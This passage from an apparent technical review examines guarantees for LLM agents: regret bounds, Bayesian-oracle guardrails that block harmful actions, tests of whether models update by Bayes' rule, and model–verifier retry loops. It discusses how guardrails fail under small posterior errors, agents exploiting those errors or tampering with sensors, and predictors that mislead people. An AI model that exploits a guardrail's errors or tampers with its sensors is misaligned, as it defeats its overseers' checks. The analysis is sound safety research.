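The last factor is the probability that T independent guesses among n candidates all miss. With 100 candidates and 100 episodes, the regret is at least 18, and if n and T grow together, this lower bound stays near 0.18 × T. With 10 candidates and 100 episodes, the bound is only about 0.001. The danger of high regret is therefore greatest when there are at least as many candidates as episodes and the recommended actions reveal little about which candidate is correct.

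He and colleagues restore regret of order √T by spending occasional episodes on exploration that can distinguish the environments. RAFA's basic theorem needs no exploration because it assumes a condition on prediction errors in unvisited states, and two variants of RAFA drop that condition by exploring. RAFA's bound is also an average over environments drawn from the prior, so it allows poor performance in rare ones, while the bound of He and colleagues applies to each environment separately. Accounting for training error adds a term H² × T × Δ to their bound, where H is the number of steps per episode and Δ combines the errors of the trained components. With 10 steps and Δ = 0.001, this term adds 0.1 per episode, before constants, however long the system runs.

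In *A Principled Framework for Knowledge-enhanced Large Language Model*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) reuse RAFA's proof for a system that answers questions by repeatedly querying a knowledge base. They again obtain √T regret under three assumptions: the LLM's training data mirror the distribution of knowledge in the base, its beliefs follow the true posterior, and a judge gives "unerring reward signals" about whether it has gathered enough information. The judge may itself be an LLM, and the theorem doesn't cover the case where it wrongly approves an incomplete set of facts, which stops the loop and leaves the system to answer from them. The paper reports no experiments.

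### Bounding the probability of harm

The exact posterior can also support a safety guarantee. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider a guardrail, a program that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks it if the risk of harm is too high. The true risk depends on which theory of the world is correct, which nobody knows. They compare the problem to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. The others can outvote that member, so it is safer to listen to the most alarmed member whose theory is still plausible. The mathematics determines how plausible a theory must be to count.

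When observations are independent and come from a fixed source, the posterior of the true theory tends to 1, provided its prior is above zero. After enough data, the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability therefore gives an upper bound on the true risk. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. An agent's observations are also rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next, so the more useful results drop the independence assumption.

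Their proof follows the inverse of the true theory's posterior. Write w for that posterior now, p*(z) for the probability that the true theory gives to the next observation z, and m(z) for the average probability that all the theories give to z, weighted by their posteriors. By Bayes' rule, the inverse posterior after observing z is (1/w) × m(z)/p*(z). Its expected value under the true theory is

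Σ_z p*(z) × (1/w) × m(z)/p*(z) ≤ 1/w

because p*(z) cancels and the values of m(z) add up to at most 1. The inverse posterior therefore never rises on average. In the slot machine example, if the generous theory is true, its inverse posterior starts at 2. A payout, which has probability 0.8, lowers it to 1.25, and a failure raises it to 5. The average is 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.

By Ville's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and never rises on average has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. Setting k = 1/δ gives Proposition 4.2: with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. If the prior is 0.01 and δ = 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that the posterior will ever fall below 0.0005.

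Proposition 4.3, the weak harm bound, follows in one line. The true theory's posterior times its harm probability cannot exceed the largest such product among all theories. Dividing by the floor gives

true harm probability ≤ max over theories of (posterior × harm probability) / (δ × prior of the true theory)

With a prior of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the divisor is 0.0005, so the bound is 2,000 times the largest product. Certifying that an action has at most a 1% chance of doing harm therefore requires the product to be no more than five in a million for every theory. A theory with a posterior of 0.9 would have to assign harm a probability below about 1 in 180,000.

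Propositions 4.4 and 4.5 avoid the multiplier. Their method ranks the theories by posterior and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, the floor ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is always kept. The highest harm probability given by any kept theory is then an upper bound on the true harm probability.

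For example, suppose 100 theories start with a prior of 0.01 each and the evidence rules out all but three:

| Theory | Posterior | Harm probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| B | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.000099 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |

The Bayesian average puts the risk at 0.07%. The weak bound is 2,000 × 0.0005, or 100%, which is true of any action. With α = 0.0004, the set keeps all three theories and the stronger bound is 50%. If theory A is true, as the evidence suggests, a guardrail based on that bound will block an action with a risk of 1 in 10,000.

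The example is an easy case because every theory has the same prior. In general, choosing α requires a lower limit on the prior of the true theory, and nobody can identify that theory. A system that considers many detailed theories will give each a tiny prior, so α must be tiny too, and the set may then include some very alarming theories. If the true theory has a prior of zero, there is no guarantee. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a learner who considers only two theories, one that the coin is biased towards heads and the other that it is equally biased towards tails. The learner's posterior keeps swinging from near-certainty in one wrong theory to near-certainty in the other.

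Their framework also handles some tampering with the evidence. The theories "harm has occurred" and "the sensors have recorded harm" fit the data equally well while the sensors work, so no amount of such data can separate them. Both are likely to stay in the set if α is low enough. The guardrail can then block the first attempt at tampering, provided that tampering counts as harm under the first theory.

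### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with 10 arms, which explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold. A hidden list of 10 zeros and ones determines the average reward of each arm, so there are 1,024 possible lists, and the program computes the exact posterior over them. Each game lasts up to 25 plays. They ran 10,000 games for each setting. They compared the guardrails based on the propositions with two others, one that uses the Bayesian average and one that is given the true list.

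When α was close to zero, the guardrail based on Proposition 4.5 blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like the Bayesian average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The theorem gives a guarantee only when α is near zero. With a prior of 1/1,024 on the true list, a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing when α is above about 0.001.

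The bound often held even at values of α where the theorem doesn't ensure it, but mainly on the less dangerous arms, where an underestimate matters less. At high α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of arms that had a 50% chance of exploding. A limit on the risk of each action also allows risk to accumulate over many actions. Many explosions occurred even with the cheating guardrail when it allowed a risk of up to 10% per play, since 25 plays at 10% each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

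### From an exact posterior to a trained network

The bandit experiment doesn't test approximation error, because its posterior is exact. For realistic problems, Bengio and colleagues expect to train a neural network to estimate the posterior, and they list several unsolved problems. The guardrail may be far too cautious. Finding a cautious but plausible theory requires a search every time the agent proposes an action, and complete theories of the world are too large to handle. Someone must translate an ordinary-language description of "harm" into a quantity with a probability. The network will also make errors, and the agent might learn to exploit them.

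In the example with three theories, an error of 0.0007 in one probability, which is very small by most standards, is enough to make the guardrail fail. If the network estimates the posterior of theory C at 0.0003 instead of 0.001, C drops out of the set and the bound falls from 50% to 0.1%. The bound depends on the least likely theories in the set, and training a network for overall accuracy does little to make its estimates for those theories accurate.

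Later work in this line has moved away from relying on the most alarming theory. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recommends averaging the risk over all plausible explanations, so that an AI system doesn't arbitrarily commit to one of two equally good ones. That works well when the alarming explanation has a posterior of one half, but when its posterior is 0.001, as theory C's is, averaging gives a reassuring risk estimate of 0.07%.

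In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address a different risk, that training produces a predictor that misleads people in pursuit of some goal. Their design trains a network to approximate the posterior, never rewards it for the effects of its answers, and puts a guardrail around it. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, under assumptions about how training proceeds and how rare such predictors are. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Few possible predictors do this, and training does not directly push towards them. For instance, if one predictor in a trillion is dangerous at the start, and training raises that share at most a millionfold, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

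This improves on assuming an exact posterior, because it needs only a weaker assumption about the pattern of errors. However, it is easiest to accept that dangerous predictors are rare if errors on different questions are nearly independent, and they may not be, because one network answers all the questions with the same weights. A single wrong generalisation, such as treating a whole class of chemicals as harmless, could lower thousands of risk estimates at once, even if the network has no goal of lowering them.

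Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse and honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They also measure harm using the posterior rather than the true probabilities. The 2024 bounds connect the two, but only if the posterior is exact and the true theory's prior has a known minimum. Neither paper provides a guarantee about actual harm from a trained predictor. That would require connecting the predictor's output to the exact posterior and the posterior to the true probabilities, and in particular limiting the network's error for unlikely but dangerous theories.

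## Do language models in fact reason by Bayes' rule?

A language model's answers can show that the exact Bayesian assumption is false for that model, even though nobody can read a posterior off its weights. Answers that come from Bayes' rule must be consistent with one another in certain ways, whatever the prior. If a model's answers are not, the assumption is false for that model.

### The martingale test

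The most useful of these constraints applies to data whose order carries no information, such as flips of one coin or the outcomes of patients in a clinical trial. Statisticians call such data exchangeable, which means that every reordering of a sequence has the same probability. A Bayesian who believes that a coin has a fixed but unknown bias treats its flips as exchangeable, and must then also satisfy

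P(flip n+1 is heads given the first n flips) = P(flip n+k is heads given the first n flips) for every k

The martingale property implies that imagining further data, drawn from one's own predictions, doesn't change a prediction on average. Suppose a coin has come up heads 7 times in 10, and a Bayesian whose prior carries almost no weight puts the chance of heads at 0.70. An imagined head would raise that to 8/11, and an imagined tail would lower it to 7/11. Since 70% of the imagined flips are heads, the average is 0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.70.

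Suppose a tester shows a language model the same ten flips, and the model also gives heads a probability of 0.70. The tester has the model write 20 more flips, adding each one to the prompt before the next, and then asks again for the probability of heads. Over 1,000 such continuations, the average answer is 0.76. No prior over fixed coins can produce that gap, so the property fails. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because if the answers have a standard deviation of 0.1, their average has a standard error of 0.003.

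The tester doesn't need to know the coin's true bias or the model's prior, but passing the test proves little. A model that always answers 0.5 satisfies the martingale property without learning anything.

Failing the test doesn't rule out all Bayesian reasoning either. A model that predicted web text perfectly would be Bayesian about web text, by the identity that Zhang and colleagues use. But people who invent coin flips tend to alternate too often, so invented sequences on the web are not exchangeable, and a perfect predictor of them could fail the test. Such a model would still violate RAFA's assumption, which concerns the agent's own environment.

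### The founding experiments

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) turned the property into a practical test. Its motivating example is a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses an LLM to predict the rest before deciding whether to stop early. If the model's predictions are not exchangeable, the forecast for a patient can depend on whether the model predicts that patient's result first or last.

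They tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. For each model they generated many continuations and checked whether the average value drifted and whether earlier values predicted later changes. They compared the results with the range in which an exact Bayesian's results would fall 95% of the time, given a vague prior.

| Data | Observed | Generated | Result |
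|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips (30%, 50% or 70% heads) | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the range; GPT-4 was the main exception |
| The same coin flips | 50 | 100 | Deviations more frequent |
| Numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | Every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated |
| Symptoms and diagnoses in words | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated |

The failures on long coin sequences are the weakest evidence here. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues therefore concentrated on short continuations. The failures on numbers and clinical text are stronger evidence because they occurred on continuations only half as long as the data.

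A Bayesian's uncertainty, measured by the spread of its estimates, should shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the number of observations n grows. In a further test, the spread for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly. This matters for regret because the √T bound depends on how fast the agent learns.

### Order effects and drift

The main reply is that the test penalizes language models for a feature of their architecture. They attach a position code to every token, since order matters in ordinary text, so the same flips in a different order are a different input. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, argue that models should be judged by their performance averaged over all orderings. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that order effects shrink as sequences grow. In a commercial OpenAI model, they measured how much the log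 probability of the final flip changed when the model was given one more of the preceding flips. The average change fell from 0.74 in sequences of 10 flips to 0.26 in sequences of 50.

This decline is less reassuring than it looks, because an exact Bayesian would also react less to each new flip as flips accumulate. With a uniform prior, the same measure would be about 0.11 for 10 flips and 0.02 for 50, so the model's reaction went from about 7 times the correct size to about 13 times.

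Position codes don't seem to explain the size of the order effects either. When Chlon and colleagues rearranged the same 20 flips, the commercial model's probabilities had a standard deviation of about 0.1. In models they trained from scratch with position codes, it was at most about 0.001. A program can average predictions over k orderings, which divides the noise from ordering by √k, but any error common to all orderings remains. RAFA doesn't do this, and averaging would make no sense for memories whose order matters.

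In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same question repeatedly, with the earlier answers in the prompt. In Llama, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Drift fell when they started the sequence with a few answers from separate calls, and fell further when they fine-tuned the models to make early probabilities match later ones.

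Less drift sometimes came with worse probabilities. On a set of common-sense questions, starting with five separate answers raised Llama's accuracy from 50% to 78%, matching its accuracy when it answered each question once. But its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.13 to 0.20. Adding fine-tuning lowered the error to 0.07. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but doesn't ensure calibration. Repeated answers to one question contain no new data, so these results provide little evidence about how a model learns from data.

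### Updates of the wrong size

Other researchers compare a model's updates with the correct ones. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models broadly follow Bayes' rule on biased coins and that most of the error comes from poor priors. This is a fairly mild fault in a learner, because enough data will outweigh most priors.

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested models on everyday statements. In a typical case, they measured how much the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" changed a model's odds that the speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen and not Shakespeare. They compared this with the change Bayes' rule requires, given how probable the model makes that sentence for a fan of each author. Over 6,460 cases, the correlation between actual and required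 changes rose from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. With few exceptions, larger models were more coherent.

But a correlation doesn't measure the size of the updates. Every model listed moved less than half as far as it should have, so evidence that should turn even odds into 9 to 1 turned them into roughly 3 to 1 at best. A model whose only fault was making each update half the right size would still reach the truth, with about twice as much data. But even the best model also moved in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time. All of these models were pretrained without the further training that turns a model into an assistant.

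Larger assistant models can err in the opposite direction. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on up to 100 coin flips. The smaller models' probabilities often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' often went too far towards 0 or 100%. Since the direction of the error varies, a designer can't correct it with one fixed factor.

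In a second task, the models saw 50 film ratings from a user of one of four types, and had to infer the type and predict the user's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues measured the total variation distance between the models' answers and the exact Bayesian ones, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for those with no overlap. Between the 3-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the distance fell from 0.61 to 0.45 for the user's type but rose from 0.28 to 0.53 for the rating. Some gap was inevitable, because the exact calculation used each type's full rating distribution and the models saw only averages. But a planner like RAFA's depends on predictions, so a better guess about the hidden type doesn't help it if the predictions get worse.

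Training can help a language model reason more like a Bayesian. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied versions of Gemma-2 9B that recommend one of three flights after seeing a user's earlier choices. A version fine-tuned on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian agreed with the Bayesian choice 84% of the time, compared with only 69% for a version fine-tuned on the users' true choices. In theory, perfect training on true outcomes produces a Bayesian predictor, so the 69% shows how far a practical amount of training can fall short.

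### Writing out the calculation

All of these tests take the answer directly from the model, without letting it do any intermediate work. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared models with and without reasoning, where a model writes out its working before it answers.

Filbry and colleagues asked three models for probabilities of real future events and first looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that are each fair by the model's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.5, someone who buys a bet on each at those prices pays 1.10 and gets back 1.00. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, more than half of the scenarios yielded a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule of probability. When the questions were asked in a single conversation,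 the rate fell to 10% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. The same inconsistency could affect agents like RAFA, which divide their work among separate calls, although RAFA's calls do share a memory.

Two further tasks tested how well models learn from evidence. In 20 Questions, the model had to identify an animal. In ProteinWorld, it chose among six experiments to classify an invented protein into one of eight classes. Without reasoning, all five models tested finished both tasks giving the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points below that of an exact Bayesian that chose its own questions or experiments.

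Reasoning closed most of this gap for the three models that supported it. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, their posteriors were nearly exact, and Gemma-4-31B matched the exact Bayesian's performance. In 20 Questions, Gemma-4-31B's updates stayed mostly consistent for up to 10 questions. In a harder version of ProteinWorld, where the probabilities have no simple formula, Gemini-2.5-Pro correctly concluded that it needed a simulation but then made up the results. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation, and its error fell almost to zero.

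These are the best results so far for the Bayesian assumption, and they show that the failures of older or non-reasoning models are not a permanent limit. However, the ProteinWorld prompt contains the prior and the complete probability model, so the model only has to calculate from correct inputs. In 20 Questions, the exact calculation uses the model's own judgement of how likely each answer is for each animal, so it tests whether the model is consistent with those judgements, not whether they are true. An agent in a new environment must supply correct probabilities itself, and reasoning may not be enough in that case. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that reasoning models over-reacted to new data in optimisation tasks.

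### Is approximately Bayesian good enough?

Approximate Bayesian updating is good enough for many purposes. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) found that LLMs' non-Bayesian updates often led to better results than exact Bayesian computation. They take this as a sign that the models' probabilities describe the world wrongly, in which case exact updating only carries the error forward. A practitioner could reasonably prefer the approximate updates, but the theorems assume exact ones, and a small error that never shrinks can undo RAFA's √T rate.

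The same is true of Thompson sampling, a method that draws one theory at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true. With exact posteriors, its regret over T steps in standard slot-machine problems grows like √T. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (2019) proves that a small constant error at every step can make regret grow in proportion to T. *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* (2020) gives an example in which the error shrinks like n^(−α) after n observations, yet regret still grows at least like T^(1−α). Over 10,000 steps, T^(1−α) is 100 for α = 0.5 and about 4,000 for α = 0.1, so the error must shrink fast to keep regret low.

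The choice of measure matters too. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how far one distribution is from another, depends on which of the two comes first. One direction mainly penalises a model for giving too little probability to theories that are plausible under the true posterior, and the other for giving too much to theories that are implausible under it. *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (2022) proves that regret can still grow like T in the worst case when the divergence is small in only one direction, but that bounding both directions prevents this for the improved method it proposes.

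To apply a regret bound with an error term to an agent like RAFA, someone would have to measure how far the LLM's predictions are from those of the exact posterior, given the memories the agent accumulates in its own runs. They would have to include actions the agent considered but didn't take, because an agent that underrates a good action may never try it. They would also have to track how the distance changes over time.

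Only small errors in predicting the next state are tolerable. If the total variation distance for the next state is at most d in every state the plan might reach, the error in an action's estimated value is at most γ × L × d/(1 − γ), ignoring errors in the predicted rewards. With γ = 0.9 and values between 0 and L = 10, a distance of 0.01 allows an error of 0.9. A distance of 0.28, the smallest average for film ratings in BayesBench, allows an error of about 25, which exceeds the whole range of values, so the bound guarantees nothing.

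None of these studies measures how far a model's predictions are from the correct ones when an agent chooses which data to collect. Falck and colleagues detect incoherence, and Imran and colleagues report a correlation, but neither gives a distance. BayesBench gives one, but only for a fixed list of films. Filbry and colleagues come closest, because they compare the model's posterior with the exact one for the evidence that the model gathered. An average KL divergence of 0.02 between the two, for example, would imply an average total variation distance of at most 0.1. If a program then computed predictions from the model's posterior and the known probability model, the same bound would apply to the predictions for every experiment, including those the model never ran.

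But their runs last at most 20 questions or six experiments, so they can't show whether the error shrinks over thousands of steps. The limited evidence on longer runs suggests that the error grows. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that updates in strategic games were roughly Bayesian at first and became less so as play went on.

One can also measure regret directly, without examining the posterior. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) used LLMs to carry out the steps of a classic algorithm based on Thompson sampling. In one environment with random outcomes, the agent's regret grew linearly when it used GPT-4o, but was about as low as the classic algorithm's when it used o1-mini. Performance got worse in larger environments. For someone who plans to use the agent in a similar environment for a similar time, a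 measured regret curve is more informative than a theorem whose assumption nobody has checked.

The harm bound has no equally direct substitute, because the harm it is meant to prevent should be rare. The bound can also fail because of errors that an average KL divergence can hide. In the earlier example with three theories, lowering the alarming theory's posterior from 0.001 to 0.0003 made the guardrail fail. If the lost probability goes to the leading theory, the KL divergence from the exact posterior is only about 0.0005, which would look nearly perfect in ProteinWorld.

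## What is proved when a model and a verifier work in a loop?

The theorems about Bayesian agents rely on the model's predictions, with no check on them. For code and mathematics, a second program, called a verifier, can often check each answer. Typically, a language model proposes code, a proof or a loop invariant (a statement that stays true every time a loop in the code repeats). The verifier either accepts the proposal or returns an error message, which is added to the prompt for the model's next attempt.

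A guarantee that such a system works may mean that every accepted answer is correct, that the loop will eventually end, or that it will end soon. These guarantees require different assumptions.

| Claim | What it requires of the model | What it requires of the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Every accepted answer is correct | Nothing | It never accepts a wrong answer |
| The loop ends with a correct answer | Its chance of success stays above some fixed positive number on every attempt | It accepts correct answers and no wrong ones |
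| The loop ends soon | That number is not too small | The same |

A maximum number of attempts makes any loop end, but it may then end without an answer.

### The 4/δ theorem

Dantas and colleagues study whether the loop between model and verifier ends, and how soon. The four stages of their pipeline are writing the code, compiling it, finding loop invariants, and having an automatic solver prove that the code meets its specification. Each attempt has the same chance of success δ, whatever happened before, and after a failure the pipeline repeats the current stage.

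The number of attempts at one stage then follows the geometric distribution, so a stage takes exactly k attempts with probability (1 − δ)^(k−1) × δ. The first attempt always takes place, and with probability 1 − δ the stage starts again, so the mean m satisfies m = 1 + (1 − δ)m. This gives m = 1/δ and hence the total of 4/δ. The probability that a stage is still unfinished after k attempts is (1 − δ)^k, which tends to zero as k grows for any positive δ, so the loop ends with probability 1.

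Another passage of the paper gives the exact mean as 4/δ − 3 and treats 4/δ as an upper limit on it. The formula 4/δ − 3 cannot be right for this pipeline, because at δ = 1 it gives only one attempt in total for four stages. The theorem's figure is correct.

The theorem also includes a bound on unusually long runs, which is false as stated. According to this bound, the probability of needing more than k attempts is at most α(1 − δ)^k, where α is a constant. But a run is unfinished after k attempts if it has had three successes or fewer, and the number of ways to place three successes among k attempts grows like k³, so no constant α is large enough for every k. At δ = 0.5, α is at most 8 under the usual definitions, so the bound gives a chance of about 1 in 16,000 of needing more than 17 attempts. The true chance is 1 in 157. An engineer who used the bound to set a time limit would cut off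 about a hundred times as many runs as expected. Long runs still become exponentially rare, but later than the bound implies.

A more practical problem is that the pipeline never returns to an earlier stage. When the solver cannot prove that the code meets its specification, the code may be wrong, and then more attempts at the proof will not help. If every failure sent the work back to the first stage, the loop would need four successes in a row, which at δ = 0.5 takes 30 attempts on average instead of 8.

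### Ninety thousand trials without a model

Dantas and colleagues report 90,000 trials, all of which reached the end, with averages very close to 4/δ. For each of nine values of δ from 0.1 to 0.9, a program drew 10,000 sets of four numbers from the geometric distribution and added up each set; no language model was involved. At δ = 0.5 the average was 8.012. The trials took about 0.10 seconds of processor time in total.

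These trials check that four geometric variables with mean 1/δ have a sum with mean 4/δ, which the proof already established. They can't show whether a model's retries follow a geometric distribution, because that distribution was built into the program. Dantas and colleagues list tests with real models as future work. They still conclude, without support from the simulation, that such systems will virtually always converge, "validating deployment in production environments regardless of capability".

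The paper's evidence about real models is a table of δ values between 0.36 and 0.88, taken from earlier research. These are success rates across tasks. For example, Baldur, a system that writes mathematical proofs, has a value of 0.479 because it proved 47.9% of the theorems it was given. The paper's theorem needs the success rate across retries of a single task, which could be very different. If Baldur had a 47.9% chance on every theorem, a few retries would prove nearly all of them. If it always proved the same 47.9% of theorems, the loop would run forever on the other 52.1%.

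### Uneven success rates

Suppose that 90% of tasks have δ = 0.5 at every stage and the other 10% have δ = 0.01. The average δ is 0.451, so the formula predicts 4/0.451, or about 8.9 attempts per task. But the easy tasks take 8 attempts on average and the hard ones take 400, so the true mean is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 400 = 47.2. If δ is zero for even a small share of tasks, the mean is infinite.

A short trial could easily miss this because more than half of all tasks finish within 8 attempts, as expected from the formula. In the long run, the hard tenth of tasks accounts for 85% of the attempts.

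Measured success rates vary widely between problems. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed thousands of answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to 128 problems from a mathematics benchmark. The model's average success rate was 27% per attempt. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. At the measured rates, ten attempts would have solved only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

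The mean number of attempts can be infinite even if no task is impossible. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) consider the case where the share of problems with a success rate below p is proportional to p^a when p is small. A problem with success rate p takes 1/p attempts on average, and the average over all problems is infinite whenever a is 1 or less. For a small Llama model on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, they measured a at 0.34. At that value, dividing p by ten roughly halves the share of problems with success rates below p, but multiplies the attempts needed at that rate by ten. The infinite mean is an extrapolation, since nobody can observe extremely low success rates directly and they estimated a from at most 100 attempts per problem. The result does show that the average number of attempts on solved tasks may be a poor guide to how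 many the rest would need.

Meir and colleagues propose moving on to another problem after each failure and returning to the failed one later. They prove that this solves more problems for a given number of attempts than any other way of dividing independent attempts. In a single-stage version of the earlier example, working on each task until it is solved takes an average of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.8 attempts per task. With an endless supply of new tasks, moving on after each failure takes only 1/0.451, or about 2.2, attempts per solved task, so the average success rate is the right number to use in that case. In a test on real software bugs, the method needed 17 to 36 times fewer attempts to solve the same number of bugs. It helps a company with a long backlog, but not someone who needs one particular flight controller verified.

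### Success rates that change between attempts

The theorem also assumes that δ stays the same from one retry of a task to the next. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) ran four published repair tools and a simple baseline with three models, allowing up to ten repairs per task. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four repairs, and there was almost none after the seventh. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) reports a similar pattern for LDB, one of the same tools, with 15 more attempts after the fifth adding only 2.4%.

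Gains would shrink after each round even with a constant δ, because fewer unsolved tasks remain. But two other features of the results are evidence against a constant δ. First, the share of completed tasks levelled off at a different ceiling for each tool, whereas with a constant positive δ for all tasks it would approach 100%. Second, in one version of a code-writing tool, the first repair raised the number of completed tasks by 871% on average. If each task had a fixed success rate, a second attempt could raise the number by at most 100%, even if the rates differed between tasks. That version of the tool shows the model the tests only after its first attempt fails, so the second attempt has a far better chance. The purpose of such a loop is to give the model feedback, and that feedback makes the assumption of memoryless retries false.

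The ceilings may arise because some tasks are too hard for the model from the start, or because its chances fall as failed attempts accumulate in the prompt. Only many retries of the same task can distinguish these explanations. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) describes HumanEval tasks that no tested model solved, even after four rounds of repair. But a model with a δ = 0.2 chance of success on each attempt would still fail all five attempts 33% of the time.

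Most of the theorem holds under a weaker assumption. If every attempt has at least a δ_min chance of success, whatever happened before it, the loop still ends with probability 1 and takes at most 4/δ_min attempts on average. A positive chance of success on every attempt is not enough without that lower bound. If the chances on successive attempts at one stage are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the loop has a 50% chance of running forever.

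Dantas and colleagues suggest tracking the recent success rate to handle changes in δ. When the rate falls below 0.3, they would clear the model's context or make its output more random. Clearing the context could help if earlier failures are making later attempts worse. If the task is too hard for the model, the resets will repeat and the loop still won't end.

### The resampling ceiling

The 4/δ theorem treats the verifier as the ground truth. Many loops rely instead on unit tests, which run the code on a few sample inputs, or on another LLM acting as a judge, and both accept some wrong answers. Suppose that each attempt is correct with probability p, and that the verifier accepts every correct answer and accepts a wrong one with probability f. An attempt is then both correct and accepted with probability p, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted answers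 that are correct is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.3 and f = 0.1, this is 0.3/0.37, or 81%. More attempts can't raise it, because each new attempt has the same odds as the last. Iyengar proves that the chance of having submitted a correct answer after N attempts is this ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s is the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt, here 0.37. This chance is 30% after one attempt, 73% after five and 80% after ten.

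A verifier that accepts more wrong answers also makes the loop end sooner. If it accepted everything, the loop would always end after one attempt, with an accuracy of 30%. On an impossible task, an imperfect verifier would eventually accept a wrong answer and end a loop that would run forever with a perfect one. So a proof that the loop ends is not evidence that the result is right.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed how much this ceiling matters in practice. They used HumanEval's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to decide which accepted programs were correct. Many weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, no matter how many attempts they had. These models are now old, but the same formula applies to newer ones.

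Uneven difficulty makes the problem worse. Stroebl and colleagues model Llama 3.1 8B's performance by treating 58% of tasks as easy, with p = 0.87, and the rest as hard, with p = 0.13. The tests accept 25% of wrong programs, so the ceiling is 96% on easy tasks but 37% on hard ones, where most accepted programs are wrong.

An answer accepted after many rejections is also less trustworthy than one accepted at once, because the rejections suggest that the task is hard. In the earlier mix, 90% of tasks had a success rate of 0.5 and 10% had a success rate of 0.01. With a single stage and f = 0.1, 89% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are correct, compared with 58% on the sixth and 16% on the tenth. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts re-examined accepted answers and found a larger share of false positives among tasks that had needed more attempts. LLM judges underestimated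 the problem.

Giving up early can therefore be best, even if attempts cost nothing. Stroebl and colleagues found that if accepting a wrong program did four times as much harm as accepting a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined this way.

To calculate the ceiling, a designer must measure f separately for each model. Iyengar found that HumanEval's tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This is consistent with the finding that weaker models produce more false positives, because that finding uses a different denominator. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder to catch. If the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%, the strong model still has the higher ceiling, at 97% compared with 88%. However, a designer who switched from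 the weak model to the strong one but kept the old value of f would expect a ceiling of 99.8%.

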